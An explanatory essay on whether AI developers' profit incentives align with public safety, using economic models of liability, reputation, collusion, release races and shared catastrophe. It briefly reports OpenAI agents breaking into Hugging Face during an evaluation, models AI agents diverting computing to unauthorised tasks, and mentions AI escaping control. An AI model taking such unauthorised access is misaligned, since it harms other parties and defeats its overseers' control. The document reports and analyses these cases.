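# AI Companies' Commercial Incentives and Public Safety under Competition

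## What it means for a company's interests to match the public's

AI companies decide how fast to train new models, how long to test them and when to put them on sale. These decisions affect the companies' profits and the safety of people who may never buy anything from them. The firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. They compete hard in a market that has grown very quickly. People who study the industry disagree about whether pursuing profit leads these firms to be as careful as the public would want, and whether that changes when growth slows or rivals catch up.

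A company's interests match the public's when the choice that earns the company the most is also best on balance for everyone, including the company. This depends on the effects of the choices available, not on whether the company is greedy or high-minded. Its interests can match the public's on one decision, such as what to charge, but not on another, such as how long to test.

AI companies often say that what is good for their business is good for the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a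 stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It tells investors that it has to balance their financial interests against that purpose and against the interests of the people its conduct affects, which implies that these can conflict.

### The growth claim and its rivals

One view is that AI companies' interests match the public's while the market grows fast and diverge when growth slows or competition tightens. *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* (2024), by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, gives the clearest statement of the part about growth. In economics, a rent is income above what a competitive market would allow. O'Reilly argues that while a new market expands, the leading firms earn their rents by creating value for customers, suppliers and even competitors. Once expansion slows, they keep profits up by taking value from those same groups. His examples are Google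 and Amazon, and he places OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of the same cycle. This shift doesn't require bad intentions, because financial markets reward growth and punish any slowdown, which directly hurts employees who hold stock options.

In *Why decentralization matters* (2018), the investor Chris Dixon argues that platforms start to treat users and outside developers differently at the top of the S-curve, when adoption flattens out. Until then, a platform courts them because they make it more valuable. Afterwards, the easiest way for it to keep growing is at their expense.

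Both writers mainly had in mind customers and business partners, who deal with the company and can eventually notice that the service has got worse. Extending their reasoning to the release of a dangerous model takes a further argument. O'Reilly makes this step quickly, naming opioid makers and cigarette companies as examples of the same incentives. In his account, extraction begins after the market consolidates, when customers have few other places to go, so more rivals ought to protect the public. Under the growth claim, however, tighter competition is one of the causes of harm.

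Other accounts deny that growth is what keeps a company's interests aligned with the public's. One blames competition alone, because a firm that pauses to test loses ground to one that doesn't, whatever the growth rate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that the odds of a catastrophic error also rise with the number of developers who could make one. If each developer has an independent 2% chance of such an error, the risk is 2% with one developer and nearly 10% with five, even though none has become more careless.

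Others think the danger comes from how much developers stand to gain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, which builds a group judgement from a series of questionnaires. One anonymous participant argued that developers could gain trillions of dollars from AI able to automate the whole economy, while nobody could hold them liable for the casualties if that AI escaped control. On this view, every developer has reason to hurry and skimp on safety. This is one respondent's argument, not a finding of the panel, but if it is right, the public should worry most during the boom, the opposite of what the growth claim implies.

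Another possibility is that the interests never matched, at least on harms to outsiders. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists data centres' effects on clean water and the risk of catastrophe among the harms that firms do not take into account when deciding to release and scale up their models. If so, fast growth may have hidden a gap that a slowdown would expose rather than create.

### Growth now, growth expected, and rivals

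The growth claim conflates quantities that can change independently. Present growth, the rate at which sales are rising now, mostly affects how a firm treats its customers. A firm that signs up millions of new users a month can increase revenue without charging existing users more or showing them more ads. When few new users sign up, those become the quickest ways to raise revenue.

Expected growth, the size a company expects its business to reach in several years, can encourage both caution and haste. A company that expects to grow large has something to lose from a scandal, which is a reason to be careful. But it also has more to gain from racing its competitors, and if it has signed long contracts based on that growth, it can pay for them only by growing.

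The number of competing firms affects the odds that one of them makes a bad mistake, and how closely matched they are determines how much a firm loses by waiting. A firm two years ahead can spend three months on extra tests and lose little. But close rivals also give customers somewhere to go if a firm treats them badly.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic had slowing growth, expectations of enormous future growth and close rivals all at once. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), growth then slowed to about 45% over the third quarter, a pace that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. The company had meanwhile committed roughly $800 billion to computing, which makes sense only if growth continues for years. Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus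 to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. If a company in that position cut its safety testing, an observer could not tell from the cut alone which of the three conditions was responsible.

### Externality and liability

Economists describe one gap between private and public interest as an externality, a cost or benefit of a firm's action that falls on others and does not enter the firm's accounts. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives the example of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the platform during a cybersecurity evaluation, so one firm's AI imposed costs on another firm. Externalities can also be good. A student who pays $20 for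 tutoring that she values at $100 gains $80, none of which becomes revenue for the seller.

Liability is the part of the harm a firm causes that it has to pay for. Payment moves money from the firm to other people but doesn't undo any of the harm. Liability matters because a firm that expects to pay will think harder before it acts.

### One firm deciding whether to release

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model these ideas in *AI Safety and Competition* with a single firm whose product may prove unsafe. They set the firm's profit from a safe product to 1 and measure everything else in units of that profit. A safe product also gives customers a benefit of C. An unsafe product does harm D to society, of which the firm pays L, and L is never more than D. The product is unsafe with probability λ (lambda).

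Take first a single period with no opportunity to test. The firm earns 1 with probability 1 − λ and loses L with probability λ. Release pays if (1 − λ) − λL is above zero, which means

λ < 1/(1 + L).

Society gains 1 + C from a safe product and loses D from an unsafe one. It wants release if (1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD is above zero, which means

λ < (1 + C)/(1 + C + D).

The two thresholds are equal when L = D/(1 + C), that is, when the firm pays the same fraction of the harm as it keeps of the benefit.

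Suppose that C is 3 and D is 40. A safe product is then worth 4 in total, of which the firm keeps 1, and an unsafe product does 40 in damage. Releasing the product is worthwhile for society if the chance that it is unsafe is at most 4/44, or 9.1%. The risk the firm will accept depends on its liability.

| Firm's liability (L) | Highest risk the firm accepts | Highest risk society accepts | Result |
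|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 9.1% | Firm releases too readily |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | Interests match |
| 20 | 4.8% | 9.1% | Firm is too cautious |
| 40 | 2.4% | 9.1% | Firm is far too cautious |

Both kinds of error leave society worse off. At a risk of 15%, a firm with liability of 4 expects to make 0.25 and goes ahead, although society expects to lose 2.6. At a risk of 7%, a firm with liability of 20 expects to lose 0.47 and shelves a product that would have been worth 0.92 to society.

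The firm in the bottom row pays for all the harm it does but keeps only a quarter of the benefit, so it is more cautious than society would be. Lydia Nottingham describes a related disagreement in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* One school would make AI developers pay for all the harm they cause and support innovation with public subsidies. The other would spare them expensive liability because they capture only part of the value they create. Both approaches can work in the model. Liability of 40 plus a subsidy of 3 for a safe product gives the firm the same payoffs as society, and liability of 10 without a subsidy produces the same threshold for release. But the second school's argument justifies only reducing liability, not removing it, because a firm with zero liability releases at any risk short of certainty.

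The size of the discount depends on C, which is hard to measure. If customers gained 9 instead of 3, the right liability would be 4, the level at which the firm was reckless in the table. Some disagreements about whether AI companies take too much risk may come from different views of how much good their products do.

Choi and colleagues then add a second period, so the firm can spend the first on internal tests, which catch an unsafe product with some probability and never flag a safe one. Early release also has a benefit, because real use shows whether the product is safe and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Suppose that the tests catch 80% of unsafe products and that both periods count equally. With C at 3 and D at 40, the best choice for society is immediate release below a risk of 11.1%, testing first between 11.1% and 33.3%, and no release above that. A firm with liability of 10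 would choose the same, because the condition for a match is still L = D/(1 + C). A firm with liability of 4 would skip the tests at any risk up to 23.8%, and after a clean test it would release a product whose initial risk was as high as 55.6%. These results assume that the firm can withdraw an unsafe product, which it could not do with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run the trained parameters.

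The condition does not include growth, so if profit, customers' gain, harm and liability all double, the thresholds stay the same. But growth can still matter indirectly. Suppose the market and the potential harm both grow tenfold, while the firm's liability stays at 10 because it cannot pay out more than it has. Society's threshold stays at 9.1%, but the firm's rises to 50%. This example puts numbers on the anonymous expert's worry about trillions of dollars.

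Slower customer growth can also make a firm less cautious. Suppose a firm with few new customers to win raises its prices and now keeps 2 of the total gain of 4, without driving anyone away. With liability still at 10, the risk it accepts rises from 9.1% to 16.7%, although nothing has changed for society as a whole. Charging customers more can therefore lead a firm to take more risk with everyone else, so O'Reilly's account of rents has some bearing on safety. Neither effect requires a competitor, and Choi and colleagues find that adding one can cause premature release even when liability is set correctly.

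Pinter gets a similarly two-sided result for investment. In his model, AI agents divert some of their firms' computing capacity to tasks the owners never authorised, and the more they divert, the likelier an economy-wide loss becomes. Each investor treats this shared risk as given, because no single investor can do much about it. Under certain conditions, the market then builds too much AI capacity. In a numerical example with two sectors, the market builds too little in one, because expansion there raises the price of the other sector's output and draws that sector's AI back to useful work.

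### Harms that stay out of the accounts

A firm can err in either direction, but there are reasons to expect AI companies' liability to fall short. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) include market failures among the things that make AI risks hard to manage. They write that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch between companies' incentives to spend on reducing risk and what would be best for society, but they don't estimate the size of the shortfall. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety, they write, when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source.

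Each of these lowers L while D stays the same. If a faulty system costs ten million people five dollars each, the damage is $50 million, but few of them will hire a lawyer over five dollars. If a harm surfaces after fifteen years, the executives who approved the release may have left, or the company may have closed. When harms are hard to trace, courts might award full damages but only one victim in ten might be able to prove which product was to blame. A harm of 40 would then cost the firm 4 on average, as in the top row of the table.

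Many of the people harmed also have no part in the transaction. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI tools that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The company gets revenue and the user gets the image, while the person depicted suffers the psychological and social harm and cannot switch to a competitor because she was never a customer.

Victims can already seek compensation through tort, contract and criminal law, but Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether these are adequate for AI. Responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the application's builder, the business that deploys it and the user. Outsiders often can't connect a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't fully disclose how they manage risk. Agents that act with less human oversight add to the uncertainty.

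Even a harm that everyone can trace may be larger than the firm can pay for. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and potentially of the whole insurance industry. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* has a fuller version of the passage, in which Anthropic also doubts that insurers have the expertise. For an event of that size, L cannot exceed what the company and its insurers can pay, however large D becomes, so raising the damages further by law would not change the firm's calculation.

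## How the prospect of future customers rewards care

The fear of losing customers can keep a firm from cutting corners even where no court would award damages. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how strong that fear has to be to have this effect.

If nobody enforced contracts and managers cared only about money, a firm selling a product whose quality buyers can judge only by using it, such as a hamburger, could make a cheap version, charge the price of the good one and keep the difference. If buyers told each other and nobody came back, the firm could do this only once. Cheating would then pay unless the profits on later sales were worth more than the one-off gain.

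The prospect of future customers deters a firm from cheating on quality only if it expects to profit from them. If competition pushes the price down to cost, the firm gives up nothing when its customers leave, so it always cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers can count on good quality only if they pay more than that quality costs to produce, and they compare the extra to protection money.

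### The condition for refusing a shortcut

Suppose a firm earns a profit of m this year and expects it to grow at a rate g each year. The firm discounts future money at a yearly rate r, so a dollar next year is worth 1/(1 + r) dollars now. Next year's profit is then worth m(1 + g)/(1 + r) today, and each later year's profit is worth (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before. As long as g is below r, all profits after this year are together worth m(1 + g)/(r − g) today.

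Klein and Leffler assume that customers always find out. Let q instead be the chance that customers discover the shortcut and leave. The firm then expects to lose q times its later profits, so it refuses a shortcut only if

saving < q · m(1 + g)/(r − g).

A hypothetical firm earns 100 today, has a discount rate of 12%, and faces a one in five chance of losing its customers if it takes a shortcut.

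| Expected growth per year | Value today of later profits | Limit on the saving | A shortcut that saves 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2,700 | 540 | Firm refuses it |
| 0% | 833 | 167 | Firm takes it |
| −10% | 409 | 82 | Firm takes it |

The same firm with the same managers is careful in the growing market and careless in the other two. This result is the strongest formal support for the growth claim. Klein and Leffler note in a footnote that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller margin to stay honest. With these numbers, the firm starts taking the shortcut once expected growth falls below about 1.8% a year, even if the market is still growing.

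The firm's choice depends on how much growth is still to come. Suppose the market is growing at 8%, but the firm expects this to last two more years, with level profits afterwards. The limit is then 193, so the firm takes the shortcut while its sales are still rising fast. With three years of growth left, the limit is 205 and the firm refuses the shortcut. A company could therefore start cutting corners well before its accounts showed any trouble.

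The example assumes that the shortcut saves 200 whatever the growth rate, which suits a shortcut such as hiring fewer testers but not one meant to win customers. If early release would raise all of a firm's later profits by a tenth unless customers found out and left, both the gain and the loss would be fractions of the same later profits. The growth rate would then cancel out, so faster growth would not make the firm more careful.

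### Qualities that customers can't see

Shapiro (1983) argues in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* that a high-quality product has to sell for enough above cost that its maker would rather keep its reputation than cut quality for a short-term gain. Suppose care raises the cost of each unit from 30 to 50, and the discount rate is again 12%. If buyers always notice a careless unit, the price has to be at least 52.40.

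An earlier version, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), also covers qualities that buyers may miss even after purchase, with safety features as the example. If buyers notice a careless unit only one time in five, the margin has to be five times as large, and the price rises to 62. The condition above gives the same answer at zero growth. Buyers who don't know what safety costs may well mistake a cheaper, less careful rival for a bargain. Reputation is therefore a weaker incentive for safety than for most other qualities, even when the customers are the ones at risk.

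*Countercyclical Pricing in Customer Markets* (Bagwell, 2004) builds the growth term into a full model, though the firms in it are tempted to raise prices. Customers learn a firm's price only after choosing where to shop, so a firm can always overcharge those who have already come. If customers would respond by boycotting the firm for good, the lowest price it can credibly keep to falls towards cost as growth rises and climbs towards the monopoly price as growth falls. This fits O'Reilly's account of how platforms treat their users. But it is only the best outcome for customers out of infinitely many. In another, firms charge the monopoly price throughout the boom because customers expect nothing better from any of them.

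### Rivals who hold back together

A frontier developer also has to consider what its competitors will do. Suppose several developers would all be better off if each tested its new models for three months. No contract binds them, so each keeps testing only because the others would retaliate by dropping their own tests. Economists have mostly studied this problem in pricing, where rivals keep prices high without a formal agreement.

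Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, find that the temptation to undercut a collusive price is often greatest when demand is high. In the model in their 1984 working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, a firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market for one period, and then a permanent price war wipes out everyone's profits. The gain depends on current demand, while the punishment depends on average future demand, which a good year doesn't change because the model treats demand in each period as independent of the last.

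Suppose two firms each earn 100, and either could take the other's 100 by undercutting it. The resulting price war would cost each of them 150 in later profits, so both hold back. If a one-off surge in demand doubles their profits, undercutting gains a firm 200 while the price war still costs 150, so they stop holding back. If the market instead doubled permanently, the price war would cost 300, and they would continue to hold back.

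When the market is about to shrink, by contrast, undercutting is profitable. Each firm still earns 100, but both expect profits to halve, so a price war would cost each of them only 75. In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) let both current and expected demand vary. They find that the gain from undercutting is greatest in booms, but that collusion is hardest in recessions because firms have so little future profit to lose. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. In *Collusion over the Business Cycle*, Bagwell and Staiger (1997) agree that rivals can sustain higher prices in booms when growth tends to persist, and they interpret Rotemberg and Saloner's result as one about temporary shocks.

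The two results differ mainly in the kind of boom they assume. On this reasoning, lasting growth helps rivals restrain themselves, while a brief period of exceptional demand makes restraint harder. However, Knittel and Lepore (2006), in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, find that Haltiwanger and Harrington's result can reverse when capacity is expensive enough, which complicates the argument for an industry that buys as much equipment as AI does.

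The historical evidence is also mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars that broke out when demand was strong, among railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s. But the two largest production wars within OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, came in 1986 and 1997, when demand was extremely low.

Price collusion is also an imperfect analogy for restraint on safety. Customers gain when a cartel collapses, whereas the public would lose if developers stopped testing. Rivals usually notice a price cut quickly, but a developer can shorten its tests without telling anyone, which slows retaliation and makes restraint harder to maintain in both booms and slumps.

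### What competition does to the condition

Reputation theory only partly supports the growth claim's view of competition, because competition changes two terms in the condition and can move them in opposite directions.

Kranton (2003) observes in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* that Klein and Leffler assume firms don't compete for market share. In Kranton's model, a firm can win customers by offering high quality at a lower price, provided customers believe the firm would still earn more by keeping its promise than by breaking it. Each round of such offers reduces the profit margin that makes the promise believable.

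Competition can give firms more reason to take care. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) starts from a monopolist that has done good work for so long that everyone is convinced it is competent. Customers put a failure down to bad luck and keep paying, so the firm can slack without losing them. When the firm has rivals, a disappointed customer stays only if it still looks better than the alternatives. In the equilibria Hörner studies, customers leave after a single bad experience. This keeps capable firms working hard, but it also drives some of them out of business through bad luck.

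If new rivals halve the no-growth firm's profit to 50 but raise q, the chance that customers leave after a shortcut, from 20% to 50%, the firm's limit rises from 167 to 208. It now refuses the shortcut that saves 200. If the rivals cut its profit to 15, its limit is only 125 even when customers are certain to find out and leave. Some competition can make a firm more careful, but a price war can undo this. Lock-in, customers' reluctance to leave because they would lose money, time or data by switching, lowers q again.

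### Safety as something AI customers buy

Many of the frontier developers' customers are businesses that build products on the models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or the agency pays a fine. The developer first decides how much to spend on making the model safer for everyone. It then bargains with each agency over a fee, and the agencies decide how much to spend on further safety training with their own data.

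The agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so part of its gain comes from them. Competition therefore leads the agencies to spend more on safety. Tsoy also compares their spending with the level that would be best if travellers' gains from the service are counted along with profits. If competition is strong enough, the agencies spend more than that too. This takes at least three agencies when their services are nearly interchangeable (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) and at least eight at 0.5. The comparison leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to travellers, so it doesn't prove that the agencies are too careful.

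The developer, on the other hand, may spend too little on safety, because its work helps every agency but it collects only part of the value in fees. Together, the agencies would pay more for a safer model, but each negotiates alone, so the developer never receives the extra money. Making the developer take over some of the agencies' existing liability doesn't help, because it passes the cost on in its fees. Open-weight models may make things worse. Tsoy finds that total safety investment is generally lower when agencies use one, because no upstream developer is paying for it.

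In the model, a bigger market generally raises spending on safety, which gives the growth claim a little support. But fiercer competition among the agencies can reduce total spending, because lower profits leave each agency with less to gain from a safer model. Tsoy considers only errors that more training data can reduce and deliberately excludes catastrophic risks, for which the developer's own decisions probably matter most.

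There is less evidence that real customers pay for safety. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune in December 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. He was describing his own company's selling point, so this is weak evidence of demand. It's also unclear how far this kind of control protects anyone other than the customer. For example, a bank wants a model that follows its instructions, but that may not protect the people the bank turns down for loans.

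In early 2026 the Secretary of War demanded that Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, remove safeguards that limited its models. The contract was at stake, and he threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, which could cost it other defence-related business. Anthropic refused, and its sales kept growing fast. Even if the whole contract had fallen within the first half of the year, it would have been only about 1.2% of revenue for that period.

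That growth can't be credited to the refusal, because sales were already climbing steeply and nobody knows how they would have gone if Anthropic had given in. But the figures show that the company could afford to refuse, since giving in would have been worth little next to the future profits from everyone else. Even a company with no principles might have refused if it thought that a few percent of its other customers would mind its giving in. For a developer with a tenth of the revenue, the same contract would have been worth 12% of sales and the decision would have been much harder, so the episode fits the growth claim in that limited sense.

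### Harm to people who aren't customers

The chance q combines the chance that a shortcut comes to light with the chance that customers leave when it does. Customers are likely to leave once they learn of a shortcut that harms them, but they may stay if it harms somebody else.

In late December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began using it to produce sexualised images of real people, including minors. These users were getting what they wanted, so xAI had little reason to fear losing them. The company limited image generation to paying subscribers, and it added technical restrictions after California's attorney general opened an investigation. The identifiable pressure came from the state, not from paying customers.

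Some customers do care about harm to others, and a company may drop a supplier whose name has become an embarrassment. If this puts 2% of the firm's expected future business at risk, instead of 20%, the firm accepts any shortcut that saves more than 54, even with 8% growth. The condition also doesn't depend on the size of the harm, so a shortcut that costs outsiders 10 million is as attractive to the firm as one that costs them 1,000 if equally few customers leave.

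### A catastrophe that ends the market

A large enough disaster would also destroy the firm's own future, which gives it a reason for care, but the firm can't lose more than its later profits. Suppose a shortcut saves 200 and carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that closes the market for good. The firm with 8% growth has 2,700 in later profits at stake, so its expected loss is 27 and it takes the shortcut. If the catastrophe would cost society a million, the expected harm is 10,000. The firm refuses the shortcut only when the chance of catastrophe is above 7.4%, while without growth it would accept a chance of up to 24%. Growth makes the firm more careful, but it still takes risks whose expected harm to society far exceeds what it saves.

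Having several developers makes this worse, because each has less reason to protect a future that another may destroy. Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance each year that a competitor's mistake will end the market. This works like a higher discount rate. In the table above, it lowers the growing firm's limit from 540 to 131, and the firm takes the shortcut it used to refuse. A chance of about 6% a year is enough to change its decision. Coming to believe that AI is dangerous could therefore make a developer less careful, if it thinks the danger comes from its competitors.

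In the extreme case Klein and Leffler describe, everyone knows when a firm will stop selling, and no margin is large enough to keep it honest. The firm would cheat in the final period, so buyers won't pay for quality then. With no later sales to protect, it would also cheat in the period before that, and so on back to the first. Uncertainty about the end date can prevent this, and AI developers don't know when, or whether, their present market will end. But a developer that expects the next generation of models to decide which company wins has little reason to worry about what its customers will think of it in ten years.

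## Releasing before a rival does

A firm that delays a release for testing may lose customers to a rival in the meantime. First-mover advantage is the extra market share or profit that goes to the firm that releases first. The larger this advantage is, the more a careful firm stands to lose by delaying.

### Why being first might pay

Choi and colleagues list several sources of this advantage in AI. Users' prompts, corrections and preferences help a company improve its model, and a better model attracts more users. AI also does more and more of the programming at AI companies, so the company with the best internal models may build the next ones faster, an argument they take from the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra. Customers find it hard to replace an assistant that has learned their habits or become part of their daily work. Training costs are also rising so fast that a market of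 a given size can support fewer and fewer developers.

Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, whom Choi and colleagues cite in a footnote, argue that user data gives less of an edge when rivals can get similar data or when a model soon learns all it can from it. Choi and colleagues don't estimate how large the advantage is. They also suggest that part of it may be a premium for proven safety, because only the early product has a track record. In that case, customers would be rewarding the firm for evidence it got by testing the product on the public.

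### Two firms and two periods

In their model, two identical firms each choose whether to release a product in the first period or spend that period testing it privately. As in the one-firm version, a firm with the whole market earns 1 per period from a safe product and loses L from an unsafe one, and each product is unsafe with probability λ. Tests catch an unsafe product with probability β.

The firms build their products in similar ways, so their risks are correlated. The correlation ρ runs from 0, when one product's safety reveals nothing about the other's, to 1, when both are safe or both are unsafe. The chance that both are safe is

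(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

If λ is 0.2, this is 64% when ρ is 0, 72% when ρ is 0.5 and 80% when ρ is 1.

Firms that release together each take half the profit or loss. Release reveals whether a product is safe, and an unsafe one leaves the market. If only one firm releases in the first period and its product is safe, it keeps a share k > 1/2 of the second-period market, and a rival that enters then gets the rest. Second-period profits count δ times as much as first-period profits.

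Suppose first that the tests are perfect (β = 1). A firm that waits then learns everything it needs to know without harming anyone. Releasing early and alone brings in (1 − λ) − λL in the first period, which is a loss if the danger is high enough. The gain from being first is

δ × (chance that both are safe) × (k − ½).

Both products have to be safe because otherwise the firm would have no competitor to keep out.

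### A race that neither firm wants

Let λ = 0.2, L = 5, ρ = 0.5 and k = 0.8. Releasing early alone costs a firm an expected 0.2, and being first is worth 0.216δ. If the rival also releases early, the two firms share the first-period loss, so early release costs each only 0.1. The table gives one firm's expected profit in each case.

| Weight of the later market (δ) | Both wait | Firm releases early, rival waits | Firm waits, rival releases early | Both release early | What happens |
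|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.456 | 0.224 | 0.34 | Both release early |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.128 | 0.112 | 0.12 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 0.2 | 0.088 | −0.069 | 0.045 | −0.012 | Both wait |

When δ is 1, a firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early, and each ends up with 0.34 instead of 0.44. This is a race to the bottom, where rivals all take less care than they would jointly choose. When δ is 0.5, a firm waits if it expects its rival to wait and releases early if it expects its rival to release early. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out. With these numbers, a race is possible once δ passes 0.46 and certain above 0.93.

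Liability that would lead a single firm to make the best choice for society doesn't prevent two firms from racing. If a safe product gives customers a benefit of 3 and an unsafe one does 20 in harm, that liability is 5. The race then leaves the two firms worse off by 0.2 in total and society as a whole worse off by 0.8. To guarantee that both firms wait, liability has to exceed 4 + 2.16δ, which is 6.16 when δ is 1 and 14.8 when δ is 5.

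These figures assume that the firms divide a fixed profit. Choi and colleagues also consider firms that lower each other's profits when both are selling. If the first-mover advantage is strong, this competition makes a race to the bottom certain under a wider range of conditions, which gives some support to the half of the growth claim about competition.

### What a bigger future market does

Choi and colleagues define δ only as the weight of later profits and don't discuss growth, but later profits may weigh more because firms expect the market to be larger. On that reading, expected growth causes the race. Firms would wait if they expected the market to shrink to a fifth of its size, and rush to release if they expected it to hold steady or grow. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reports a similar result for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that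 can do all the intellectual work people can. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

This seems to contradict the reputation argument, in which expected growth makes a firm careful because a shortcut puts its future customers at risk. In the two-firm model, a firm loses no future customers by releasing an unsafe product early, since perfect tests would have kept that product off the market anyway. Suppose instead that a firm that waits can repair an unsafe product, and that a firm whose early release does harm loses all its later customers. A firm that releases early and alone then has an 80% chance of keeping 80% of the later market and a 20% chance of keeping nothing. That averages 64%, compared with 50% if both wait, so a bigger future market still encourages early release. Growth makes the firm more careful only when the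 chance of harm exceeds 37.5%. The effect of growth therefore depends on whether a firm expects to lose more future customers by releasing late or by releasing a product that does harm.

### Waiting for somebody else to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow to release. When tests are imperfect, a release reveals something that testing can't. If two firms' products are alike, each can learn this from the other's release, so both may wait for the other to go first.

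In this example, the danger is still 20%, the liability 5 and δ 1, but the tests catch only 85% of unsafe products, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and the first mover keeps only 55% of the later market. If one firm releases early, it expects to earn 0.24, while the firm that waits and watches expects 0.36. If both wait, each expects 0.26, and if both release early, each expects 0.30. Each firm does better by waiting whatever its rival does, so neither releases early. Yet the firms would earn 0.60 in total if either did, compared with 0.52 if both wait. With the same customer benefit and harm as before, the public would also be better off with an early release.

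Which error occurs depends mainly on the danger and the first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues work this out for a liability of 1 and equal weights on the two periods. As the danger rises, the typical error changes from racing to waiting, and above a danger of about 73%, no firm would release early with or without a rival. At a danger of 60%, firms race to the bottom only if the first mover keeps more than 75% of the later market. These results assume that firms settle on the better outcome when two are possible; if they don't, races are much more common. Greater similarity between products generally makes both errors more likely, because it raises the chance of facing a safe competitor later and makes a rival's experience more informative.

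### If a release can't be undone

Learning from a release is valuable only if the firm can then withdraw the product. In the race example, suppose that the tests catch 80% of unsafe products instead of all of them. When δ is 1, early release by both firms is worth 2.72 to society and waiting is worth 2.27, so the apparent race to the bottom is the better outcome. Waiting is better only if the tests catch more than about 88% of unsafe products.

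This result reverses if an unsafe product stays in use and does the same harm again in the second period. Early release is then worth −1.6, while waiting is still worth 2.27. A company can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't take back a pathogen or a stolen password somebody obtained with the model's help.

Real developers also have options between full release and no release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer whose new model would help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. Defenders have to build and test a repair, while attackers need only a working attack, so giving both sides the model at once favours the attackers. The developer can instead give it to defenders first, which is also the developer's own best choice in 80–95% of simulations. The simulations use language models' estimates as inputs, so the percentages depend on how accurate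 those estimates are.

### When the catastrophe hits everyone

In the two-firm model, a firm's unsafe product does its rival no harm, but some of the disasters people fear from AI would hit every developer. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even this shared threat does not restrain developers.

Two players race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the AI is safe, while the other gets nothing. If the AI is unsafe, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. Let p be the chance that it is safe. The player that deploys expects

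pV − (1 − p)D − I,

and the player that holds back expects

−(1 − p)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever pV is greater than I.

Suppose that deploying costs 20 and has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each player 1,000. If a rival is going to deploy, deploying beats holding back once the prize is worth more than 25, but its expected value is positive only above 275. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". With a prize of 100, a player expects to lose 140 by deploying and 200 by holding back, so both rush to deploy. If the disaster would cost each player 10,000, the expected losses are 1,940 and 2,000. The difference is still 60, but the suicide region now extends to 2,525.

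Tan concludes that a warning incident, a serious but survivable disaster, won't stop the race by itself. If the players learn from it that D is larger, their decisions don't change. If they learn that p is only 0.4, the prize that triggers deployment rises from 25 to 50, which is still far too low. In Choi and colleagues' model, by contrast, a firm that sees a rival's product fail can decide to keep its own similar product off the market, because it would have to pay for the harm.

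A warning can even speed up the race. A player that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has a further reason to deploy first, and the larger it believes D to be, the stronger that reason is. The added benefit is D times the difference between the two chances of safety. If the player puts its own AI's chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the benefit is 100 when D is 1,000, so it would accept the cost of 20 to deploy an AI with no commercial value. Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as people who have justified racing on similar grounds.

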